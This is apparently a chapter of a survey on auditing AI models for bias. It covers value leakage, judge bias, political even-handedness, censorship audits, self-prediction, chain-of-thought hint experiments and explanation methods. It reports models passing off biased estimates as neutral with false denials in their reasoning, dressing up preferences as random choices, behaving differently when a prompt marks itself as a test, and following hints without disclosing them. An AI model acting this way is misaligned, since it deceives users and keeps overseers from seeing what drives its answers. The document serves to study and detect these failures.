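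In the researchers' donation bet, the user asks for the most accurate estimate of an obscure quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that a donation will go to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause if it is below. A second version swaps the causes. The threshold is the model's median answer to the question without the bet, so if a model ignored the bet, the donation would go to the good cause half the time. The researchers collected 100 answers to each version of nine questions, or 1,800 per model.

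Let $p$ be the share of answers on the good side, averaged over both versions. If a share $\beta$ of answers is biased and always lands there, while the rest split evenly, then

$$p = \beta + \frac{1-\beta}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta = 2p - 1.$$

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest bias, at about 0.8, meaning roughly 90 percent of their estimates were on the good side. GPT-5.6 had the smallest bias among the leading models, at 0.16, or 58 percent.

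In one case, an estimate below 40 million would have helped the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million spots, then 52.6 million, then 48 million, which it called "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". It kept revising its assumptions and finished at 36 million.

To measure disclosure, a judge model read each chain of thought with the numbers blanked out. It recorded whether the text admitted bias, mentioned a possible bias, said nothing about bias or denied it. Any single answer on the good side might be unbiased, so the researchers could calculate only a minimum number of false denials. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers land on the good side. By the formula, 800 of them are biased and 100 are there by chance. If 500 of the 900 deny bias, at most 100 of those denials can be true, so at least 400 are false.

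By this method, answers in which the model openly aimed for the good cause could account for much of the bias in Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Claude models, a large share of the bias could be explained only by false denials. The replies that users see mostly didn't mention the subject. For commercial models, the researchers usually had only summaries of the reasoning, and these summaries can be misleading. In its full reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 almost always denied the influence and never admitted it, although some summaries had seemed to show an admission.

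Part of the effect may come from a tendency to please the user rather than from moral concerns. Bias was at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and a friend would have to run 200 metres naked. When the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity, Claude models still leaned towards the user, though less strongly.

Most tests used no system prompt. Adding the system prompt that Anthropic publishes for its Claude app cut the bias by more than half in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Adding a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the bias in almost every model tested. The bias fell nearly to zero in Opus 4.7 and turned negative in Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose estimates then favoured the bad cause more often than not. Without that sentence, few models apart from Kimi and Qwen wrote that they might be in a test, and Betley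 and colleagues conclude that suspicion of a test is unlikely to cause the bias. The reduction also suggests that testers may underestimate the bias if their prompts are obviously tests.

### Favouring the developer's own company

The donation bet is artificial, so the team also tried more ordinary questions. In one, the user is considering an investment in a named AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. Claude models gave slightly lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which develops Claude. GPT models showed no preference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google.

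A model might reasonably take this question to be about the named company's prospects. The researchers therefore asked a second question, about whether language models would lead any company to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). The company's name appeared only as a tag on a tweet the user quoted. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers more favourable to Anthropic. Claude models often noted a conflict of interest when answering the bubble question, but they rarely said whether it had affected the estimate. They mostly did not mention one when answering the tweet question.

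Slant can also come from what an answer includes. Another user asks for research papers relevant to leaving an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one. Claude Fable 5 sometimes cited a paper about how employees can reshape their jobs. It did so in 50 percent of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A judge scored its summaries of that paper on a scale from 0 (stay) to 100 (leave), and they averaged 60 when Anthropic made the offer and 53 when Anthropic was the current employer. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55 percent of replies when Anthropic made the offer and 6 percent when Anthropic was the current employer. Most other models did so less than 1 percent of the time.

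In a fourth task, coding agents (models that can work with files and software) had to pick the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, but the file randomly labelled them as the work of four different models, so an unbiased grader would choose each label 25 percent of the time. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, both preferred the labels of more capable models. On general questions, each also favoured its own company's label. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose "Claude Opus 3" 37 percent of the time and "GPT-4o" 26 percent, while Codex showed no preference between the two. In 1,000 runs, neither agent told the user that the labels had influenced its choice.

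Telling the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed the bias in both.

### Choices presented as random

In the last main task, the models first rated 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a user asked the model to settle a disagreement among friends by choosing between two of the activities at random. The researchers then correlated each activity's rating with how often the model chose it. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

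For GPT-5.5 the correlation was 0.82. It fell to 0.53 when the model could look up the exact time and use the digits as a source of randomness, and to 0.14 when it had a coin-flipping tool. The clock helped less because the model often chose which digits would favour which activity after it had looked up the time. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting but were biased at lower ones. The models' answers rarely acknowledged following a preference, and usually presented the choice as random or as a best attempt at randomness. The ratings may partly reflect the model's judgment of what is good for the user, although they generally predicted the choices better than separate ratings of the user's welfare did.

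Betley and colleagues warn against using any of these results to rank models. They developed most of the tasks on Claude models, though they first tried the leisure task on GPT-5.4. They selected tasks partly because Claude models showed leakage on them, so the results are probably somewhat unfair to Claude. A low score is also ambiguous, because a GPT model that shows no preference for OpenAI may keep its preferences out of its answers or may not have that preference.

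### Checking the judge

The grading task suggests that a judge model may favour its own developer's models. A judge may also have a political slant. *PoliticsBench* (2026) averaged the scores of three judges chosen from across the political range observed in models. The researchers calibrated the judges on one clearly left-wing answer, one clearly right-wing answer and one balanced answer. The judges separated the three well but did not place the balanced answer exactly in the centre. They agreed closely with one another, but a shared slant would skew all their scores in the same direction.

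*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models discuss international conflicts, used several safeguards. Its main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, never scored another Anthropic model. A second judge from a different developer rescored every pair of answers. Both judges also rescored some pairs with the countries' names hidden, and hiding the names made little difference. Two people rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores.

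A judge's assessment is easier to check when it answers specific questions than when it gives a single score for bias. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), several judges vote on whether an answer ignores trade-offs, uses loaded framing, omits one side's arguments or makes moral judgements that go beyond the evidence. If the judges vote that an argument was omitted, a person who disagrees can look for it in the answer.

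### Political even-handedness

Researchers have often given models political questionnaires. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a test with 2,500 political statements on which every leading model scored left of centre, but argues that such abstract tests do not resemble how models are used in practice. A model that agrees with mostly left-wing statements might still write equally good speeches for both parties.

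Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests for slant with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains requests from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether both responses have similar depth, engagement and evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Separate measures record refusals and whether a response acknowledges opposing views. Fortune (2025) noted that the test appeared during the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

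The even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. The Claude models ran with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences may affect the results, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence of a difference between the models.

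GPT-5, used as a second judge, agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 percent of pairs, while people in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85 percent. But if two judges each call 90 percent of pairs even-handed, they will agree on 82 percent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the judges differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed because one response was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how the judge applies the rubric.

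OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) varies the slant of the user's question instead. It covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case bias scores of the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107. GPT-5's scores were about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models. Charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones did.

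OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, so if 1 percent of responses concerned politics, up to 1 percent of those could be biased. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (Edwards, 2025) argues that the content of OpenAI's paper doesn't match its talk of objectivity. Two of the five faults do concern how the model treats the user's opinion rather than whether its account of an issue is accurate.

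Both companies wrote their own tests and used their own models as judges. In an independent check, *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) adapted Anthropic's procedure to test eleven models from nine developers on 14 topics in 16 languages. Their judge rated 14.5 percent of 12,318 pairs as uneven. The uneven pairs favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side, and the direction was the same in all eleven models. The worst topics were gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60 to 75 percent of pairs were even. Three judges from different developers gave overall rates of even-handedness from 85.9 to 97.2 percent, but agreed on the direction and on the worst topics. No humans checked those grades.

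"Supporting" meant arguing for environmental policies on one topic and for defence operations on another, so it did not always mean left-wing. An imbalance can also be fair, because an accurate model may write a stronger case for the side with better evidence. The goal in an even-handedness test is equal quality, and users have to decide which topics that goal is appropriate for.

Amayuelas and colleagues also measured where each model's neutral text fell between its own texts for and against the same position. Differences between the ten prompts for the same model, topic and language accounted for 88 percent of the variation. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the remaining variation as the choice of model did. A test that uses one English wording is therefore a poor measure of a model's general slant.

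Testers can also ask the public to rate answers for slant. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers. Such ratings avoid a judge model's bias, but they measure how an answer seems to readers, who have political views of their own.

### Comparing one provider with the others

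A provider may have secretly instructed or trained its model to avoid certain subjects. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, look for such policies by asking models from several providers the same questions and checking whether one model's answers differ markedly from the rest.

They measure differences in two ways. The first uses an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. They calculate the average distance between the suspect model's answers and everyone else's. The second uses a judge that scores each answer from 1 (neutral and factual) to 10 (complete censorship or refusal). For question $i$, the suspect model's deviation is

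$$d_i = s_i - m_i,$$

where $s_i$ is its score and $m_i$ is the median score of the other models. The researchers take the median of $d_i$ over all questions and compare it with the same figure for the other models.

Researchers tested eight models or services after the press reported that DeepSeek-R1 avoided questions sensitive to the Chinese government and that Meta's chatbot refused political questions.

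| Questions about | Suspect model | Its distance from the others | Typical distance among the others | Extra deviation in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.056 | 0.023 | 6 |
| US politics | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Meta | Meta AI chatbot | 0.052 | 0.027 | 2.75 |

DeepSeek-R1 stood out on China but not on US politics, so a general difference in style probably doesn't explain the result. The same model did not stand out on China when the researchers used it through Amazon's cloud service, and an open version of Llama 4 did not deviate as the Meta chatbot did. Auditors should therefore report which service they tested as well as which model.

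To check the method, Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained copies of a small Llama model on sets of answers, with 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of each set coming from DeepSeek-R1. The measured deviation rose with DeepSeek-R1's share. They also treated each of the eight models as the suspect in turn. The distance measure wrongly flagged two models on US politics, probably because of their style, but the judge flagged neither. The researchers therefore use the distance measure to screen models and the judge to confirm what it flags. Neither measure can show that a provider intended the difference.

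The comparison cannot detect a slant that all the models share. If every model's score rises by 2 points, $s_i$ and $m_i$ both rise by 2 and $d_i$ stays the same. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge this and note that models might share a bias because they have similar training data or because their providers come from the same region. The slant that Amayuelas and colleagues found in all eleven models they tested is a likely example. They could detect it because they compared each model's answers for one side with its own answers for the other.

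A deviation also does not show which model is slanted. Most of the models used for comparison came from Western developers, and the researchers say a different set could change the results. If most models evaded a question, the distance measure could flag the one that answered it fully.

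## Asking the model to explain its decisions

If a tester finds that a model treats two groups differently, the easiest way to find out why is to ask the model. The tester can ask how it would decide, or read the chain of thought that came before a decision. The tester can also work out an explanation from the model's inputs and outputs, without using the model's own account. All three methods need only black-box access.

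### Predicting its own behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour. Their nine evaluations covered behaviours including discrimination, lying under pressure, and giving way when a user disputes a correct answer. Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test of giving way, each condition is an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned correct answers in that subject. In a separate conversation, they described the situation and asked the model how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

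A model's score is the correlation between its predicted and measured rates across the conditions. A model scores well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it gives way more, even if all its percentages are too low. The researchers also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning.

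| What the model sees | All evaluations: about itself | All evaluations: about AI agents in general | Discrimination: about itself | Discrimination: about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The question about AI agents in general is a control, needed because a model can predict its own behaviour without knowing anything about itself. If every assistant gives in more often on law than on arithmetic, a model that predicts this pattern for itself will be right, but so would a person who had never used it. The general question supplies the same information and changes only whom the question is about, so a model with self-knowledge should score better on the question about itself. There was no sign of this. With the exact test questions, the 95 percent confidence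 interval for that advantage extends no higher than 0.03.

A model might answer the general question by imagining its own response, in which case equal scores would hide self-knowledge. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the instructions without the word "you", and the scores barely changed. They also found that each model's predictions about itself correlated almost as well with the other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). If the models had been drawing on knowledge of themselves, the correlation with their own behaviour should have been clearly higher.

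The discrimination test, DiscrimEval, asks for yes-or-no decisions about loans, jobs, parole and similar matters. The researchers measured how much more or less often a model favoured each demographic group than a 40-year-old white man, then asked the model to predict those gaps. By their estimate, up to three quarters of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model, so a model that knew its own biases could have predicted a lot. But when the models were given only a description of the test, their predictions were slightly worse than useless. When they were given the exact questions, their predictions added a little to what the other models' behaviour already revealed, but a model could achieve that by reading the questions carefully. These figures cover seven of the twelve model configurations, because the gaps in the other five were too noisy to score.

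Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, they put their own rate 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give way to a user in any subject. On a test of knowledge, where a high rate is good, models put their own rate higher. On DiscrimEval, the average difference was almost zero, but its gaps can favour either group, so a model could understate every gap and still have an average difference of zero.

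A model's assurance that it does not discriminate is therefore weak evidence. Showing models their own measured rates on other conditions raised the correlation to only 0.19, while a separate model that read the same records reached 0.28. An investigator who has a model's past decisions should analyse them directly.

### When self-reports are accurate

Models can sometimes report facts about themselves that they could not have guessed. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices made by 100 fictional characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each character weighed five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, by random amounts that never appeared in the training data. The researchers used new choices to work out how heavily each model actually weighed each attribute, and in separate conversations asked the model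 to state those weights.

The stated and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this training, the two models gave answers almost unrelated to the weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about flats cannot explain the result. Plunkett and his co-authors then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

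*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to make risky choices, and the models then called themselves risk-seeking when asked. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that models have also predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, even when the other models had been trained on records of that behaviour.

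But a model can learn a preference well before it can describe it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of several sizes. All of them learned to make the right choices, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. In a further run with the largest model, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82 early in training, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A tester who saw only the reports would not know whether to trust the model's early reports or its later ones. Atkinson and colleagues could tell which models reported accurately by checking whether deciding and reporting relied on the same parts of the model, but that requires white-box access.

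*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether existing experiments show that models observe their own internal states. It reports that in one well-known type of experiment, a simple classifier did as well as the model using only the input. The paper accepts that Plunkett's design guards against this, but notes that the models' reports may come from stored knowledge instead of observation. Accurate stored knowledge would be just as useful for detecting bias.

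The positive results are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's because Plunkett's models had learned narrow, consistent preferences from thousands of examples. A bias in a hiring model is more likely to be a tendency that nobody taught deliberately and that appears only in some contexts. Blandfort and Pawar also tried training models on records of their own behaviour. This made the models better at predicting that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour, and the improvement did not carry over broadly to other evaluations. Even with a correlation of 0.75, many individual weights are badly wrong, and a tester can't tell which without measuring them.

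### The hint experiments

A chain of thought might be better evidence than a self-report because it accompanies an actual decision. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes an influential early test from 2023, in which Turpin and others wrote sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, such as a suggested answer. The feature changed the models' answers, but their reasoning never mentioned it.

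Later experiments plant a hint and follow four steps.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, for example by attributing that answer to a Stanford professor.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

This is a paired test in which the hint is the changed detail. Arcuschin and colleagues used the same logic to search for unverbalized bias, but changed attributes of job and loan applicants instead of hints.

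The best-known figures come from a 2025 experiment by Chen and others, which tested whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young ran a similar test on twelve open-weight models with 498 questions, all with hints towards wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and also depended on the hint.

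| What the hint claims | Share of switches where the model acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Models acknowledged hints that resembled cheating more often than hints that applied social pressure. A name on a résumé does neither, so these rates may not hold for demographic bias.

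People who see only the final reply learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the replies did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. An employer who gave a rejected applicant only the model's reply could leave out a reason the model had written in its chain of thought.

The rates also depend on how they are measured. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, nearly twice Chen's. Young suggests several reasons, including more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by a method that searched for set phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of judge models, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), also by Young, argues that faithfulness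 is not an objective property of a model that a single number can capture. Testers should therefore compare models' percentages only within a single study.

### Newer models and wrong hints

Anthropic has stated in its reports on new models that hint tests no longer work because recent models rarely use the hints. Redwood Research tested this claim on thirty models in *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* and found that every one still followed some wrong hints. Claude models did so less often than those in Chen's experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, almost never adopted a wrong answer that the user suggested, but it often followed one in leaked grading code.

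Part of the reason may be that developers now train models not to defer to users or exploit leaked answers. Another reason is that a hint has little effect when the model can already answer the question. The thirty models followed wrong hints less often than correct ones, and almost all of them followed wrong hints more often on the harder of two question sets. A test with easy questions will therefore produce few cases where a hint changes the answer, and so little evidence of how the model reports such influence.

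Some newer models still follow wrong hints. In the Redwood test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that did so most often, and they rarely mentioned the hints. Like many recent commercial models, they show users only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left out the hint. On medical questions, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that three commercial models chose a wrong hinted answer between 74 and 85 percent of the time. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

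Models in the Redwood test were also less likely to acknowledge correct hints than wrong ones. Some of the difference arose because a model asked the same question again may solve it without using the hint. When the researchers excluded questions that a model had ever answered correctly without a hint, the typical difference shrank from 34 to 19 percentage points, but it remained in all thirty models. This may be because a model can justify a correct answer without mentioning the hint. If so, borderline job applications are a difficult case, because a model can write a sensible argument for either decision.

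### What reasoning text can still reveal

A chain of thought can be useful even if it leaves something out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that chains of thought may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, rather than as a complete account of its reasoning.

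On this view, information is most likely to appear in a model's chain of thought when the model needs to write it down. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports that eleven models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but hints that required calculation had little effect on their answers. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds that a model may leave out an influence because mentioning it would not help with the task. This is a problem for bias testing, because reacting to an applicant's name takes no calculation and mentioning it does not help the model evaluate a résumé.

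Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that some omissions are a matter of incomplete explanation. They sampled many answers to each question from three small models, and estimated how often at least one of $k$ answers that followed the hint would also mention it. If the model produced $n$ such answers and $c$ of them mentioned the hint, the estimate for that question is

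$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

When the hint was a professor's suggestion, the average at $k = 16$ reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4b but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. Extra samples made little difference for any of the three models when the hint was in metadata or visual marks.

A high figure for sixteen answers does not mean that a typical answer is candid. If each answer had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in sixteen would be

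$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

A rejected applicant who saw one explanation would probably learn nothing about the hint, but a tester can collect many explanations for the same decision and look for reasons that appear only occasionally.

A search for bias in a model's reasoning should cover more than prejudiced remarks. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions about men and women. The right answer was always that the text didn't give enough information. They labelled 257 chains of thought by hand and trained classifiers to label 27,308 more. The reasoning was about equally likely to be logically coherent whether or not the final answer was biased. Openly biased statements were one of several signs of a biased answer. Some models reasoned towards one answer and then chose another.

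A written admission of bias gives a tester something specific to check. A denial is much less useful, as the false denials in the *Value Leakage* experiments showed.

### Explaining one decision from outside

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one decision at a time, without using the model's own account of that decision. It works on scoring systems as well as language models.

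1. List the features of the input that might have affected the decision.
2. Make variants of the input with some of those features changed, and query the model on each.
3. Give more weight to the variants that are most like the original.
4. Fit a simple formula to the results, usually one that adds up a separate effect for each feature.

Suppose a screening model gives a résumé 40 points out of 100. The applicant went to a women's college and has a two-year gap in her work history. The investigator runs the model on versions of the résumé with all four combinations of these features.

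| College | Work history | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's | Gap | 40 |
| Mixed | Gap | 70 |
| Women's | No gap | 80 |
| Mixed | No gap | 80 |

Suppose the original résumé has a weight of 1, each variant with one change has a weight of 0.5, and the variant with two changes has a weight of 0.25. Let $w$ be 1 for a women's college and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be 1 for a gap and 0 otherwise. The formula that fits best is

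$$\text{score} \approx 93.3 - 20w - 30g.$$

So LIME attributes a loss of 20 points to the college and 30 to the gap. The formula gives the original résumé 43.3 points, which is close to its real score. It is less accurate for the variant with two changes, which it gives 93.3 points when the model gave it 80, because LIME is designed to describe the model only near the decision being explained.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) compares the score with that of a baseline and divides the difference among the features. If the baseline is a mixed college and no gap, the difference is 40 points. Changing the college first has no effect on the score, and adding the gap then lowers it by 40. Adding the gap first lowers the score by 10, and changing the college then lowers it by another 30. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders, so the college accounts for 15 points and the gap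 for 25.

With $n$ features, the contribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ runs over every set of features that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in the set. The model's score is $f(S)$ when the features in $S$ have their original values and the others have their baseline values. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so in practice software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

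### Imitating the whole model

An imitation model, also called a surrogate, describes a model's decisions in general. To build one, the investigator queries the original model on many varied inputs and fits a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules, to its outputs. The investigator then checks how often the two agree on new inputs.

Plunkett and colleagues used this method to measure how their models actually weighed each attribute. They fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability, to 50 choices for each character. For GPT-4o, the recovered weights correlated at 0.84 with the weights they had tried to teach. The formula suited this task well because the characters' choices followed a weighted sum.

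An imitation can agree closely with a model and still miss its bias. Suppose a model screens 500 men and 500 women, and 250 of each have at least three years' experience. It accepts all the experienced men, rejects 60 of the experienced women, and rejects everyone with less experience. An imitation that accepts everyone with at least three years' experience matches the model on 940 of the 1,000 applications. The imitation selects 50 percent of each group, but the model selects 50 percent of men and 38 percent of women, an impact ratio of 0.76. The investigator should therefore measure agreement separately for each group and check whether the model accepted or rejected the applicants on whom the two disagree.

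### Why explanations can mislead

Different explanations can fit the same outputs because they measure different things. In the résumé example, LIME put the effect of the women's college at 20 points and SHAP put it at 15. A paired test that changes only the college would show a loss of 30 points for applicants with a gap and none for applicants without one. All of these figures are calculated correctly from the same four scores. They differ because the college matters only when there is also a gap, so a single number cannot describe its effect.

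The investigator's choices affect the result too. If the SHAP baseline were an applicant from a mixed college who also had a gap, SHAP would attribute all of the remaining 30-point difference to the college and none to the gap. In LIME, giving less weight to distant variants would move the college's effect closer to 30 points. Neither method can assign an effect to a feature that the investigator did not list.

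Two imitation models can also match every recorded decision but follow different rules. Suppose the 60 rejected women all had gaps in their work history, and no other experienced applicant did. One imitation might reject all experienced people with gaps, and another might reject only experienced women with gaps. Both match all 1,000 decisions, but only the first would reject an experienced man with a gap.

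Researchers have shown that explanations can be designed to conceal bias. LIME and SHAP often query the model with combinations of features that no real applicant would have. The owner of a biased model can add a component that recognises these queries and answers them using a harmless rule, while the model still discriminates against real people. The explanation then describes the harmless rule. An owner can also fit many imitation models with similar accuracy and publish the one that looks fairest.

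### Testing what an explanation suggests

An explanation is most useful as a source of hypotheses for paired tests. If LIME or SHAP points to the women's college, the tester can write pairs of applications that differ only in the college, with a gap in the work history in some pairs and no gap in others. Counting the discordant pairs separately in each group would show whether the college matters only when there is a gap. The tester can also write pairs to test a reason that appears in one of sixteen chains of thought.

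The tester has to test each hypothesis on new applications, because the ones that suggested it will tend to support it even if the pattern arose by chance. If the explanations suggest twenty hypotheses, the tester also has to correct for twenty tests. An explanation can omit the real cause, so the tester still has to test attributes that it does not mention, such as race and sex.

The tester can send the two imitation models applications from experienced men with gaps. If a model accepts them, it applies the rule about gaps only to women. If it rejects them too, the rule is the same for both sexes but may still disadvantage women if they are more likely to have gaps.

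## Examining real decisions and their outcomes

All the tests described so far can run on made-up applications. These show how a model reacts to a detail, but not how common that detail is among real applicants. Testers also use their own setup, while employers who buy the same software may configure it differently. The tests end with the model's decision, so the tester never learns who got an interview or how well the new employee worked. Records of real use can provide this missing information.

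Unlike the matched applicants in paired tests, real applicants from different groups differ in many ways at once, so a gap in selection rates in the records may come from the model or from differences in qualifications.

For some systems, a paired test is almost impossible. The online games that pymetrics uses to screen applicants, for example, have no name or college for a tester to swap. The tester would first have to know how the play of Black and White applicants differs, and could learn that only from real applicants.

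### Four million applications to one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 job applications, all screened by pymetrics. About 3.4 million people submitted them between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the job from those of random people in its database. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees.

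The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted anything above 0.5 as a recommendation, as pymetrics does in its own publications. The average position attracted about 2,400 applications, and the model did not recommend 41.8 percent of them. The researchers treated these as rejections because an employer is unlikely to read so many applications by hand, but they could not see what recruiters did.

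The records look acceptable under the four-fifths rule when all positions are pooled. The models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion from pooled data. Bommasani's team then applied the rule and the $z$ test to each position separately.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
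|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

These counts are corrected for the number of positions tested, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Without that correction, 136 positions (17.6 percent) had an adverse impact on Black applicants. If each position in the table had recommended every group at the rate of its most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

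About 31 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 positions. (The researchers' summary for a general audience, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives 26 percent as the share of applicants, but in the paper that is the share of applications.)

The 82 positions received about 490 applications each from Black people, more than twice the average. This is partly because a gap at a position with few applicants is rarely statistically significant, so the test flags large positions more easily. Small positions with equally wide gaps would often go unflagged, so 10.6 percent is not an estimate of the share of positions with a true impact ratio below 0.8.

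Sex by itself made little difference. The researchers found adverse impact on women at 17 positions and on men at one. When they divided applicants by both race and sex, they found adverse impact on Black women at 56 positions, which received 44 percent of Black women's applications. That share is not directly comparable with the 25.9 percent for all Black applicants, because each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate, which tends to be higher when there are more and smaller groups. This tends to lower the impact ratios.

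The main gap in the data is race, which is missing for about 60 percent of applicants, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and they expect their totals to understate the number of people affected. They are probably right about the totals, but the ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race scored differently from those who did not.

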